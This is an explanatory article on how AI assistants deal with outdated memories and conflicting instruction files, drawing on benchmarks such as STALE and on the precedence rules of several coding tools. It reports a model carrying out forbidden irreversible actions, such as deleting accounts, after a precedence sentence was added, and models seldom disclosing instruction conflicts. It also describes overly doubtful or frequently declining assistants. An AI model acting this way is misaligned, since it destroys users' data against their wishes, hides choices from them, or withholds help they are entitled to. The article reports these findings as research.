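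Half of the scenarios are same-attribute conflicts. For example, a user says she lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half are knock-on conflicts, in which a change in one part of the user's life affects another. A user who cycles to work every day later says she has broken her leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. She doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that plans her commute that week shouldn't suggest the bike.

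Language models wrote the statements from a list of 104 attributes such as commute, diet and working hours, and at least one researcher reviewed each finished scenario. The researchers then placed each pair of statements in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, and filtered out other conversations that might have revealed the change. Three separate questions follow each history, for a total of 1,200.

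| Test | Question in the cycling scenario | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Does the user still cycle to work? | Realise that the old belief may no longer hold |
| Premise | Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan? | Notice the false assumption or mention the new situation |
| Action | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Give advice that fits the new situation |

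A language model judged the answers. It agreed with human reviewers on 95.8 percent of a sample of 240, and when it erred, it usually rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted.

The table shows the share of questions that each selected system passed. LightMem is a memory system that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. CUPMEM is a prototype that Chao and colleagues built on the same model.

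| System | Same attribute: recognition | Premise | Action | Knock-on: recognition | Premise | Action | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPMEM | 91% | 78% | 32% | 89% | 75% | 43% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
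| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 0% | 11% | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among models without an added memory system, at 55.2 percent overall. When asked directly about same-attribute conflicts, it recognised 92 percent of the outdated beliefs. When a question's premise was that the same beliefs still held, it objected or mentioned the change only 30 percent of the time. No other model without added memory passed more than 5 percent of the premise questions of either type.

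Knock-on conflicts were harder for nearly every system. This is unsurprising, since the assistant has to connect the leg to the bicycle without a shared word. Models also don't always act on changes they recognise when asked. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76 percent of the same-attribute changes but acted on only 39 percent.

Chao and colleagues examined the internal workings of two Qwen models to look for an explanation of the failures. When the models passed the action test, they tended to give more attention to the conversation with the new statement, relative to the one with the old statement, than when they failed. The researchers found little sign that the models connected the two conversations before answering. They think this may help explain the failures but does not prove what caused them.

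### Results with newer models

The models in that table date from early 2026 or before, and later results are better. *TRACE* (2026) reports results with a Gemini model on the knock-on scenarios, split into three groups. In the first two groups, of 64 scenarios each, a baseline method called Static passed 78 and 70 percent of the questions, and the paper's own method passed 91 and 90 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's three knock-on scores in the original study average 46 percent, so even the baseline did much better. Most of the improvement was on premise questions. The *TRACE* scores come from a model combined with a method for managing its memory, so they don't show how much the model itself has improved.

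*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests a related ability, noticing that a short-term interest has expired. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best when it worked from a written memory, scoring 79.9 percent, but it still used an outdated preference 25.7 percent of the time. (These figures total more than 100 percent, so the score can't simply be the share of answers without an outdated preference.) In typical failures, the answer centred on something the user had finished with, such as planning a cruise or practising Spanish. Outdated memories therefore remain a problem for a newer model, though this test is too different from STALE to show a trend.

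### Requests that assume an outdated fact

STALE's very low premise scores suggest that assistants accept almost anything a question takes for granted, but its premise questions refer to "the user" in the third person, as if someone else were asking. Someone else who hasn't heard about the broken leg needs correcting. In an ordinary chat, the user asks for herself, so her request is also evidence about her situation.

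Suppose she writes, "I'm cycling in every day, so plan my bike maintenance". Assume that she would write this with a probability of 0.3 if she were riding, and 0.01 if she weren't, perhaps because she had pasted in an old message. Two months after the injury, the assistant might put the chance that she is riding again at 0.1. After her message, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.03 / 0.039 ≈ 0.77

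If she sent the same message a few days after the injury, when the starting chance was 0.01, it would raise the chance only to about 0.23. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an assistant shouldn't always resist a premise that conflicts with its memory. The assistant should believe her more readily when its memory of a temporary condition is older.

The assistant can also do what she asks and mention the doubt, for example by adding "I've assumed your leg has healed". A maintenance plan is useful even if the bike will stand in the hall for six weeks. Such an answer should pass in STALE, because the judge accepts any reply that acknowledges the new situation. The low scores therefore do show a weakness, since the models could have passed without refusing anything and most of them didn't mention the change at all.

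A wrong assumption can also cause enough trouble to justify asking first, as when a user who seems to have moved from Seattle to Portland says "order my groceries to the usual address". *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested models on personal memories that conflict in ways the available evidence can't settle, and found that the models were weakest at asking for clarification.

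*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a system that checks a draft answer before the user sees it. The system lists what the question and the draft assume about the user and compares each assumption with dated memories. It then repairs the answer, corrects the user's premise, or gives an answer and asks a question. It was better at finding outdated assumptions when the question contained them. With an open request such as "plan my commute", the draft may depend on an old belief without stating it, in which case the system has nothing to compare with the memories.

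### Why retrieving the new evidence isn't enough

An assistant might give an outdated answer because its memory system failed to retrieve the newer statement. Chao and colleagues tested this explanation on LightMem, the best existing memory system in their study, by recording the 20 memories it retrieved for each question.

| Test | New evidence retrieved | Old evidence ranked first | New evidence ranked first | Failed although new evidence was retrieved |
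|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 77.5% | 88.2% | 5.2% | 56.1% |
| Premise | 77.5% | 84.5% | 7.5% | 99.0% |
| Action | 67.8% | 25.5% | 20.2% | 78.6% |

Retrieval was therefore only part of the problem, since the model usually had the new evidence but often answered from the old. In one scenario, the user had moved from Seattle to Austin, and LightMem answered correctly when asked whether she still lived in Seattle. But when asked for resources in her Seattle neighbourhood, it put the old memory first and the highest-ranked Austin memory tenth, and gave her Seattle advice.

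LightMem could have prevented this earlier, when it stored the new statement and looked up similar entries that might need an update. The old evidence was among the top three results in 60.5 percent of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3 percent of those old entries for updating. If each case had one such entry, LightMem found the right entry in about 242 of the 400 scenarios and updated it in about 8. Most of the old beliefs stayed in memory alongside the evidence against them.

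A system can rank an outdated memory above its replacement and still answer correctly. In another scenario, a user who used to keep two nights a week free for friends had started working night shifts and now had only one free evening. When the user asked about joining sessions on Tuesdays and Thursdays, LightMem ranked the old memory first and the new one fourth, but it correctly warned against the sessions. It failed when a question assumed two nights with friends. The wording of a question can determine which memory the model uses if the system hasn't already identified which one is current.

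### Settling the question when the memory is written

CUPMEM tries to decide in advance whether a memory still holds. It sorts information about a user into slots, such as current home, way of commuting and state of health. Some slots, like home city, normally have one value at a time, while others, like lasting preferences, can have several.

After each conversation, a language model picks out the passages that bear on the user's current situation and turns them into proposed updates. For the user with the broken leg, it would put the injury in the health slot. CUPMEM then searches for older entries that the update may have undermined. It looks in the part of memory that the update directly concerns, in other parts that common sense connects with it, and among a limited number of entries from everywhere else. Searching the connected parts should turn up the entry about the user's commute.

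For each entry it finds, a model decides whether to keep it, retire it, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. "Unknown" suits the broken leg because the injury makes cycling a bad assumption but doesn't show whether the user now takes the bus, gets a lift or works at home. CUPMEM keeps retired entries in the store with the label "stale".

For each question, CUPMEM identifies the assumptions behind it and checks whether the stored entries support them, contradict them or do neither. The model that writes the answer may rely only on active entries, so it can't use the cycling memory just because its words match the question.

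CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2. But its lead comes entirely from the premise questions. Without them, Gemini would average about 72 percent and CUPMEM about 64. On the action test, which is closest to ordinary use, CUPMEM scored 32 percent on same-attribute conflicts, compared with Gemini's 71, and 43 percent on knock-on conflicts, compared with Gemini's 55.

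The underlying model may explain much of that gap, since GPT-4o-mini scored only 11 and 1.5 percent on the action test by itself. Chao and colleagues report CUPMEM's results only with this model, so we can't tell from them how a stronger model would do. The judging may also contribute, because the judge is told to fail action answers that are too vague, and an assistant that has marked the commute as unknown might cautiously offer general advice.

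CUPMEM also depends on a fixed list of slots, which limits it to the kinds of fact its designers thought of. It cost about $0.37 per scenario to run, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

### A broken leg only suspends a habit

STALE treats the cycling memory as invalid once the user breaks her leg. But she may well be cycling again in three months, and the old memory would then be right. Chao and colleagues partly acknowledge this by describing the injury as affecting the memory's "near-term applicability". They also date each question so that the new situation still holds. Their labels are therefore reasonable for the date of each question, but they don't show that the habit has ended.

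The difference between "not at the moment" and "not any more" hardly matters for a single answer, because both rule out the bike, but it matters a great deal for a system that edits its memory on this basis. If the system retires the cycling entry, it will have no record after her leg heals that she is an experienced cyclist, and she is no more likely to announce that she has started again than that she has stopped. Chao and colleagues describe no step in which CUPMEM restores an entry once the reason for retiring it expires, so she would have to mention cycling again.

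A system could instead mark the habit as suspended and link it to the injury. When the injury should have healed, the system could treat the habit as uncertain and ask the user about it if the answer depended on it. Current systems may have trouble recognizing that a habit has resumed, even when the user mentions it. In *EvalMem* (2026), a test of how memory systems handle changing facts, the cases it classes as rollbacks were the hardest, with 47.3 percent accuracy.

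Other labels depend on an uncertain inference. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in her boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The intended conclusion is that she no longer lives in Portland, but she might be on holiday in Arizona, so an assistant that changed her home address because of the scorpion would be overconfident. The researchers rejected scenarios that relied on loose associations, yet they chose this one as an illustration.

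A more serious gap is that all 400 scenarios contain an outdated belief. The judge passes a recognition answer that treats the old belief as possibly outdated, so an assistant that doubted everything it remembered could pass every recognition question and still be frustrating to use. Testing for this would require matching scenarios in which the later remark changes nothing, such as one where a cyclist sprains her wrist months before the question. Lu and colleagues similarly used paired situations to test whether models apply preferences too often.

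### The cost of retiring too much

A system that corrects only the fact it is currently checking will miss related ones. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) points out that such a system avoids damaging unrelated memories, but after a larger change it repeats the same kind of error one fact at a time. A user who moves to a new city, for example, may also have a new commute, gym and dentist. But a system that searches more widely for outdated entries may also remove more entries that are still correct.

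Three studies from August to November 2026 measure parts of this trade-off. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses changing facts about public figures and organisations. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose preferences reverse. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) gives different kinds of personal fact different lifespans.

| Study | What it measures | Main result | A cost of removing too much |
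|---|---|---|---|
| Murshed | Whether a model gives the current value when memory has held several | 98.3% correct with only the latest version, 32.7% with every version and no dates | One method left no version of 13.3% of facts in the search results |
| Zhou and colleagues | Success after a preference or a working method reverses | 87.2% on reversed preferences, against 13.8% when nothing is ever removed | After a working method reversed, clearing all memory gave 79.6%, against 95.0% for removing only contradicted entries |
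| Mullick and Tüzün | Whether the retrieved memories reflect current, expired and withdrawn facts | 76.9% of questions passed, against 61% for Mem0, a widely used memory system | On another benchmark's update questions, 33 of 70 correct, against 43 with the lifespan rules off |

Murshed's main comparison isolates the effect of keeping older versions of a statement unusually well. For all 468 test questions, two memory systems returned the same statement first, and it was the current one 98.9 percent of the time. One system had discarded the older versions, while the other returned them further down the list. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, did 65.6 percentage points worse with the older versions present, and a second model did 29.5 points worse. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of harm in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. Replacing one unrelated statement with an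 obsolete one cut accuracy from 100 to 44.6 percent for one model and to 87.8 percent for another. The prompt indicated which statements were newer, though the obsolete ones often matched the models' existing knowledge of the world.

Dating each statement is an alternative to deleting the old version. When Murshed added the year to each statement, the gap between the two systems disappeared for the first model and shrank to 1.5 points for the second. Dates are easy to add and leave the old statements intact, but they help only when the user has stated a new value. An assistant can use the date on "cycles to work every day" to tell how old the memory is, but it can't tell from the date whether the user still does it.

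The 13.3 percent in the table comes from ERASE, a method in which a model looks at the five stored facts most similar to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. When Qwen2.5-14B made the decisions, it deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. With a larger model, the most relevant stored fact was current in 95.3 percent of cases, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the model. This part of the study covered only 150 facts.

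TEPA is slower to remove anything. It files each piece of evidence under a key, such as "way of commuting", and counts how often later evidence supports or contradicts the stored value. With *s* supporting and *f* contradicting observations, it estimates the chance that the value still holds as

*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

TEPA retires the value if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A preference with ten confirmations would need 25 contradictions to fall that low, so a second rule looks only at recent evidence and retires the value when less than 34 percent of that evidence supports it. If the recent evidence is the last three observations, two contradictions are enough. One unusual request therefore doesn't erase a long-standing preference, and TEPA archives retired values so that it can restore them.

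Zhou and colleagues' preference results are less encouraging for memory in general. After the reversal, an assistant with no memory succeeded 83.7 percent of the time, only slightly less often than one with TEPA, the best method, and over the whole simulation the two were practically equal. Memory that never retires anything did much worse. The simulation also gave TEPA the right key for each observation. TEPA wouldn't detect that a broken leg conflicts with a cycling habit, because the two would have different keys, and the researchers say that such implicit conflicts are harder.

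Fortunate Recall sorts personal facts into 11 categories. The memory of a flu expires, while the memory of diabetes persists. A deadline gains weight as it approaches and loses it afterwards. "Moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" doesn't. The weight of most facts also falls with age. A fact with a half-life of *h* days has a weight of 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* days, before other adjustments such as how often the system uses it. The half-life is 6 days for preferences and habits, so a month-old preference would have a weight of about 3 percent. For identity facts, the half-life is 19 days and the weight would be about 33 percent.

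Six days, taken literally, is far too short for a line like "write in British English". But the exact figures seem to matter little, since making the decay up to four times faster or slower hardly changed which memories the system retrieved in ten of the 11 categories. Using the categories didn't make answers measurably more accurate than using three general rules for replaced, expired and withdrawn facts. It did cut the share of questions that received made-up answers from 24.2 to 12.0 percent, though this benefit didn't clearly recur on a second benchmark.

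When GPT-5.4 answered from the memories the system supplied, it declined 42.1 percent of the questions and answered 31.2 percent correctly. With Mem0, it declined 28.7 percent and answered 18.6 percent correctly. Declining is often better than inventing an answer, but users who have to repeat what they said last month may doubt that the memory is useful.

On LongMemEval's knowledge updates, the lifespan rules lowered the score from 85.9 to 79.5 percent. Mullick and Tüzün attribute the drop to the scoring, which accepts answers that include old values. That could explain why removing old values doesn't raise the score, but not why the score fell, since an answer with only the new value would also pass. Their results on BEAM, the other benchmark in the table, suggest a different reason. Switching the rules on or off changed the result on 12 update questions there, and 10 of those went wrong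 because the system had grouped facts too broadly and retired the current value.

This mistake is especially likely with preferences because people can have several at once. In one of Mullick and Tüzün's examples, "likes sushi" replaces "likes pizza", although many people like both. When Murshed included facts with several valid values, a system that kept one value per fact retained 89 percent of them, while one that kept everything and favoured recent statements retained 94 percent.

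The user is also less likely to notice when the assistant drops an accurate memory than when it keeps an outdated one. She will correct the assistant if it suggests a bike route while her leg is in plaster. But if it has wrongly dropped the memory that she loves pizza, she just gets slightly worse restaurant suggestions and can't tell why from reading them.

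## What happens when two records contradict each other?

Two records can contradict each other before the user has asked for anything. A developer's personal file may ban something that her team's file requires, or an old line may remain next to its replacement. Some makers of coding agents document which file takes precedence, while others document only the order in which the files load. Often an assistant doesn't have to choose between the records, because a sensible reading satisfies both.

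### Contradictions inside one file

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* looked for contradictions within the instruction files of 100 popular open-source projects. A language model flagged 28 cases, and one of the researchers confirmed 16. The researchers didn't measure how many the model missed, so there may be more. About 80 percent of the files with a contradiction were at least 200 lines long, compared with 42 percent of all files. This is consistent with people adding lines without rereading the old ones.

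In the instruction file for inkline, a library of interface components, one line gives the components' location as `packages/ui/components`, but another has the agent create them in `packages/components`. An agent can check which folder exists. If only one does, the line naming the missing folder is probably left over from an earlier layout or describes one the team never built.

### What the documentation promises

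The table shows which line should prevail according to each tool's documentation.

| Tool | Personal line against team line | General line against one for a folder or file type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No winner, though the project file loads later | No winner, though the file nearer the starting folder loads later |
| Codex | The project file, because it loads later | The file nearer the starting folder, because it loads later |
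| Cursor | Team-wide rules first, then project rules, then personal rules | The more specific AGENTS.md |
| Copilot Chat on GitHub.com | Personal instructions first, then the repository's, then the organisation's | The instructions for matching files |
| Copilot's command-line agent | No general order | No general order |

Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". It may not pick each equally often, but a developer can't predict the choice from the documentation. Anthropic has also withdrawn a ranking for the short rule files in `.claude/rules/`. In June 2026, it still described project rules as having higher priority than personal ones because project rules load later. The load order is the same now, but the current text reads "Neither set overrides the other". OpenAI still says that one Codex file overrides another because it appears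 later in the text.

Cursor and GitHub rank personal instructions in opposite orders. According to Cursor's *Rules*, team-wide rules take precedence so that an organisation's standards hold in every project, and an administrator can stop members turning them off. GitHub puts personal instructions first and the organisation's last. Its examples include a company that wants every answer in Spanish and a person who wants every answer in Portuguese. If the person worked for the company, Copilot Chat should answer in Portuguese, while Cursor's order would favour Spanish.

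Both choices make some sense. GitHub's personal instructions apply only to Copilot Chat on its website, where the user is usually the only reader of the answer. Cursor's agent writes code that the whole team may have to maintain. But GitHub also recommends using organisation instructions for security guidelines, which would then have the lowest priority. Cursor warns companies not to rely on such guidance as their only security control.

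Copilot's rules also vary by product. Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* gives repository files the same order of precedence as GitHub does, with instructions for particular files first, then Copilot's own repository-wide file, then AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. But GitHub says the command-line agent combines all applicable files without a general order of precedence, and it advises users to avoid conflicts.

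Cursor merges all applicable rules and Copilot Chat supplies all relevant instructions, so the model receives the lower-ranked instruction too. None of these rankings works like a software setting that replaces another. A ranking can affect the answer only if the model receives it or has learned it. An undated reply in *Rules Hierarchy in Cursor*, a thread on Cursor's forum, states that the rules have no order of precedence, but it may predate the current documentation.

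### Three lines about docstrings

Suppose the developer of the inventory program has the line "No comments in code" in her personal file. Her team's root file requires every function to have a docstring, which is text at the start of a Python function that explains what the function does. The file in the `tests` folder exempts tests. She starts a session in `warehouse/`, the project's root, and asks for a function that finds low stock, with a test for it.

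Claude Code loads her personal file first and the root file second. At that point, the agent has been told not to write comments and to write docstrings. The exemption is in the `tests` file, which loads only once the agent reads or changes another file in that folder. If the agent opens an existing test for guidance, it sees the exemption before writing its own test. If it creates a new test file straight away, it may not see the exemption until after it has written a docstring there.

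Codex also loads the personal file and then the root file, but it stops searching at the folder where the session started. The exemption is therefore not loaded unless the agent opens the `tests` file on its own. Starting the session in `warehouse/tests/` would load all three files, with the exemption last.

An agent that sees a contradiction here might drop one of the lines. Under Cursor's documented order, the team's docstring line would take precedence if the team had stored it as a project rule. Under Copilot Chat's, the developer's ban would take precedence. The same three lines would produce different code in the two products, although nobody's wishes had changed.

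The lines are compatible, however. In Python, a comment starts with `#`, and Python ignores it. A docstring is part of the function, and other programs can display it as help. A ban on comments doesn't literally cover docstrings, and it probably has a different purpose, such as stopping an agent from explaining every obvious step. The exemption then removes the requirement for tests without affecting other code. This code follows all three lines:

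```python
def low_stock(items, limit):
    """Return the items whose quantity is below the limit."""
    return [item for item in items if item.quantity < limit]

def test_low_stock_finds_small_quantities():
    nails = Item("nails", 2)
    assert low_stock([nails], 5) == [nails]
```

The exemption allows docstrings in tests but doesn't require them, so the developer's dislike of comments is reason enough to leave them out.

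With enough ingenuity, almost any two lines can be reconciled, so the agent needs a limit. A reasonable one is that whoever wrote each line would look at the finished code and agree that it did what they meant. The developer might not agree if she uses "comments" loosely and means docstrings too. In JavaScript, the wording would make the two lines harder to reconcile, because functions are usually documented with a comment above them. Even there, people do distinguish documentation from ordinary comments. In McMillan's experiment, a line in AGENTS.md banned ordinary comments inside functions but allowed documentation above them.

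If her personal file had banned "comments and docstrings", the agent couldn't follow both that file and the root file. For code that she will submit to the team, it should normally write the docstrings. In a private script outside the project, the root file wouldn't load, so the agent would follow her preference.

### What a contradiction is evidence of

A real contradiction lowers the chance that either record is right. Suppose record A has a probability *a* of still holding and record B has a probability *b*, each estimated alone and independent of the other. If they can't both hold, the chance that A holds becomes

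*a*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*)

With *a* and *b* both at 0.8, this gives 0.16 / 0.36 ≈ 0.44 for each record. Two records that seemed fairly reliable are now each more likely wrong than right, and there is a chance of about 0.11 that neither holds. If the user confirmed A recently (0.95) and B is an old line by an unknown author (0.5), A falls only to about 0.90, while B falls to about 0.05. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agent shouldn't follow the first line it reads as confidently as it would if the other didn't exist.

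The calculation assumes that both lines concern the same situation and that only one can be right. A contradiction can arise in at least three ways, and only the first fits those assumptions well.

Two lines in an instruction file may contradict each other because the team changed its practice and updated only one of them. If an old line requires npm and a newer one requires pnpm, the agent should use pnpm and tell the user about the old line. Version history can show when each line was added. The project may also contain a lock file, which records exact package versions and has a different name for each tool, so its name can indicate which tool the team has used.

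Contradictory records may also come from two people who want different things. A developer may ban docstrings while her team requires them, and both instructions can be current. Neither is an error to delete, so the agent has to decide whose wishes matter for the task. OpenAI's *Customization* suggests avoiding this problem by using the personal file for how Codex communicates with the developer and the repository's files for team and codebase rules. A personal file that bans comments in code doesn't follow that division.

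Finally, the lines may have different scopes, like the docstring rule and its exemption for tests. Both are right, so the agent should keep both and apply the narrower one where it was meant to apply. A file's folder often shows the scope, but when both lines are in the same file, their scopes may depend on a heading or on a reason that nobody wrote down.

### Why no simple rule settles every case

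Following the newest record makes sense when a practice has changed, and following the most specific one makes sense when it describes an exception. For matters that concern only the person making the request, it makes sense to follow that person's record. The table applies these three rules to four cases where they give different results.

| Case | Newest wins | Most specific wins | Requester's record wins | What people probably want |
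|---|---|---|---|---|
| The `tests` exemption is two years old, and the team reworded its general docstring rule last month | Docstrings in tests | No docstrings in tests | Undecided, since the team wrote both | No docstrings in tests |
| A two-year-old line in `stock/` requires `print()`, and last month the team switched the whole program to `logging` | `logging` | `print()` | Undecided, since the team wrote both | `logging` |
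| A developer banned docstrings in her personal file yesterday, and the older project file requires them in shared code | No docstrings | Docstrings | No docstrings | Docstrings |
| A company asked for answers in Spanish last week, and an employee's older personal line asks for Portuguese | Spanish | Unclear | Portuguese | Portuguese, if only she will read the answer |

Each rule fails at least once. These cases were easy to construct, so they don't show which rule would do best in ordinary work.

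In the first two cases, an old line for one folder conflicts with a new line for the whole project, but the better choice differs. The team probably wasn't thinking about tests when it reworded the docstring rule, but it meant to include the `stock` folder when it switched the whole program to `logging` and forgot the old line there. An agent can look for evidence of what the team intended. If the change to `logging` also replaced `print()` in `stock/`, the old line no longer has a purpose. If recent tests still lack docstrings, the exemption probably still applies.

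In the last two cases, the result depends on who will use the work. Shared code affects colleagues who never see the developer's personal file, while an explanation in a chat affects only her. The requester's record is therefore a better guide to how an assistant should talk to her than to what it should put in shared code. The fourth answer would change if she asked for a Spanish notice for the whole company.

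If the evidence doesn't show which record to follow, the agent should ask before acting when a mistake would be serious, and otherwise mention the conflict afterward, so that someone can correct the files.

### When one of the records is a memory

Claude Code's auto memory can easily contradict CLAUDE.md. Suppose CLAUDE.md requires npm and a developer tells the agent "always use pnpm, not npm". By default, the agent saves this as a note and leaves CLAUDE.md unchanged, so the model may receive both instructions in her next session. Her colleagues' agents will receive only the instruction in CLAUDE.md.

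Anthropic doesn't say whether CLAUDE.md or memory takes precedence. OpenAI calls Codex's project guidance and memories "complementary, not competing", which describes their intended roles but doesn't settle a case where one specifies npm and the other pnpm. In such a case, the note's origin matters more than its type. If the developer maintains the project and was announcing a change, the note is the better guide and CLAUDE.md needs correcting. If she was stating a personal preference, the team's choice should still apply to shared work.

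The agent can compare dates, because Claude Code records when the agent last wrote a memory file that has the standard header. But that date may be much later than the user's original statement, because the agent may have reworded the note since then.

In a chat assistant, a saved memory can contradict a custom instruction. For example, a user's custom instruction may be "write in British English", while the assistant has saved "prefers American spelling" after she wrote several letters to Chicago. If the assistant inferred that preference, it should use British English under OpenAI's rule that inferences shouldn't override explicit instructions. If she asked it to remember that she now wants American spelling everywhere, both records are her own statements, and the newer one probably reflects a change in what she wants. She may have forgotten the custom instruction, so the assistant should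 tell her about it.

Two contradictory memories saved about one person rarely come from different people, unless people share an account. Usually, either what the person wants has changed or each memory applies to a different situation. "Wants short answers" and "wants every step of a proof" could both be true of a student who asks quick questions on the bus and studies mathematics in the evening. The assistant should then keep both memories and briefly note when each applies.

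### Which record do models follow?

McMillan tested a direct conflict between two files. CLAUDE.md required a `// @tracked` comment, while AGENTS.md banned ordinary comments inside functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the required comment to 64.1 percent of functions with the ban and 63.7 percent without it.

It isn't clear why the agent added the required comment despite the ban. The instruction to add it was always in CLAUDE.md, came after the imported text of AGENTS.md, was more specific than the ban, and gave a reason, an internal audit. The agent may also have treated the audit marker as an exception to the ban. McMillan didn't swap the two instructions between the files, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

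Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, controlled the text much more carefully. They tested 14 open models on more than a thousand invented tasks, each with instructions that could not all be followed, such as different ways of writing the name of a data field. The instructions came from five sources, including a repository's configuration and a saved memory note. They kept the wording fixed and varied the order, the source and whether the instructions appeared in the same message.

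When a user's line and a memory note conflicted within one message, models followed whichever came first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before replying. When the two were in separate messages, models followed the first 23 to 63 percent of the time. When an operator's policy and the repository's configuration conflicted within the system message, models followed whichever came second 11 to 36 percent of the time.

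Claude Code and Codex both put the personal file and the project file in one message, with the personal file first. If their models behaved like the ones in this experiment, they would usually follow the personal line, contrary to OpenAI's explanation that later text overrides earlier text. Even OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, followed the first line in about three quarters of these cases. McMillan found the opposite, with the later line prevailing. But Laddha and colleagues used mostly one-line instructions and didn't test the commercial models behind these products, so their figures don't establish what happens with two long files.

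Whether the instructions arrive in one message or several could also affect the docstring example. A `tests` file that loads at launch is in the same message as the other files, while one that loads during the work presumably arrives in a later message. The assistant might therefore be more or less likely to follow the same exemption depending on the folder where the developer started. Nobody has tested this with real instruction files.

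The evidence on conflicts between configuration and memory is less direct, because Laddha and colleagues' main figures combine them with other conflicts between a line in the system message and a later line from the user, a tool or memory. The older Qwen models followed the system message line in at most 17 percent of these conflicts and the newer ones in at most 42 percent, while the two gpt-oss models followed it in 63 and 76 percent. These tests put the configuration in the system message, whereas Claude Code and Codex deliver instruction files as user messages.

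The models also rarely disclosed a conflict. A search for typical phrases found that at most 2.9 percent of the replies that chose one of two conflicting lines flagged the disagreement or hedged. So a user who sees no warning can't conclude that her records agree.

Stating which instruction takes priority helps some models. Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions by priority and told the models to follow the one with the lower number. With reasoning on, one Qwen model followed this rule in 98.5 percent of the replies that chose an option, but in only 87 percent of all usable replies. Several of the smallest models did little better than chance.

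*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a stated order of precedence between a user's memories and an agent's skills. The order worked well for two stronger models, but Llama-3.1-8B complied less often in conflicts about facts (41 percent, down from 52) and procedures (36 percent, down from 48). The researchers call such an order "a bias, not a guarantee".

A rule about which record takes precedence can also override prohibitions that should stand. Without such a rule, one model usually refused irreversible actions that the user's memory forbade, such as deleting accounts or migrating databases. After the researchers added one general sentence about precedence, which didn't mention safety or permissions, the model carried out those actions in most runs. A team that ranks one kind of record above another should therefore exempt prohibitions on irreversible actions.

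## What keeps these records accurate?

A record stays accurate only if someone notices when it becomes wrong and fixes it. Controlled experiments support just a few of the measures that might help. In an experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, correcting an outdated path stopped agents from using it and worked better than deleting it. Xu and Wu tested a sentence that makes agents follow the code instead of an outdated convention, but it leaves the wrong line in the file. The case for most other measures, such as shorter files, automatic warnings and regular reviews, rests on practical experience or a plausible argument.

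### Six common faults in instruction files

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* catalogues faults based on published advice to developers. The researchers searched Google for good and bad practices, went through the first 30 results and kept 14, six of them from well-known companies such as Anthropic and GitHub. They grouped the warnings into six faults, then looked for these in the instruction files of 100 popular open-source projects, collected in January 2026. They found two of the faults by counting lines and commits. They used a language model to look for the other four, and one researcher checked everything it flagged.

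| Fault | What it means | Files flagged | Files confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Style rules that automatic tools normally check | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | 200 lines or more | 42 | Counted directly |
| Skill leakage | Instructions that only a few tasks need | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Lines that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | A generated file that nobody has revised | 24 | Counted directly |
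| Blind reference | A pointer to another document with no explanation of what it contains | 16 | 14 |

Only nine files had none of these faults, but a few formatting rules are enough to make a file fail. The researchers didn't run any agents, so their figures show how often developers depart from common advice but don't measure how much harm that does. McMillan's experiment found no detectable harm from file length.

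Conflicting instructions and init fossilization are the most relevant to accuracy. The researchers counted a file as fossilized if it had only one commit, whether or not a command such as `/init` had generated it. All 24 projects had changed since they added the file, two of them in more than 1,500 commits. The files could well have become outdated, but the researchers didn't check whether they had.

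The other faults affect accuracy indirectly, because somebody has to keep every extra line up to date. The longest file in the sample, from a tool that makes JavaScript code hard to read, had 1,477 lines. One section listed the product's features, which users need to know but an agent fixing a bug usually doesn't.

Lint leakage is the most common fault and also the most debatable. The catalogue's example is a style guide in the AGENTS.md of Google's adk-python, a toolkit for building agents. The guide requires `snake_case` function names, which nearly all Python code uses anyway, but it also requires two-space indentation, where most Python projects use four. An agent couldn't guess the indentation rule, so that rule is good evidence of what this team wants, although the catalogue lists the whole section as a fault. The maintainers later moved the section into a skill file, which shortens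 AGENTS.md but leaves them just as many lines to maintain.

### Facts the agent can read for itself

A line that repeats what the code already shows can become wrong when the code changes. Claude Code's checkup command, `/doctor`, looks for such lines in a project's CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, it proposes cutting directory layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews, but keeps pitfalls, reasons, and conventions that differ from a tool's defaults.

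In the inventory project, the line "The stock code is in `stock/`" could be cut, because an agent will see the folder as soon as it lists the files. The line "Use print() for warnings, because the shop's tills show only printed output" should stay, because an agent couldn't learn about the tills from the code. If Gloaguen and colleagues are right that overviews don't help agents reach the relevant files sooner, cutting overviews loses little.

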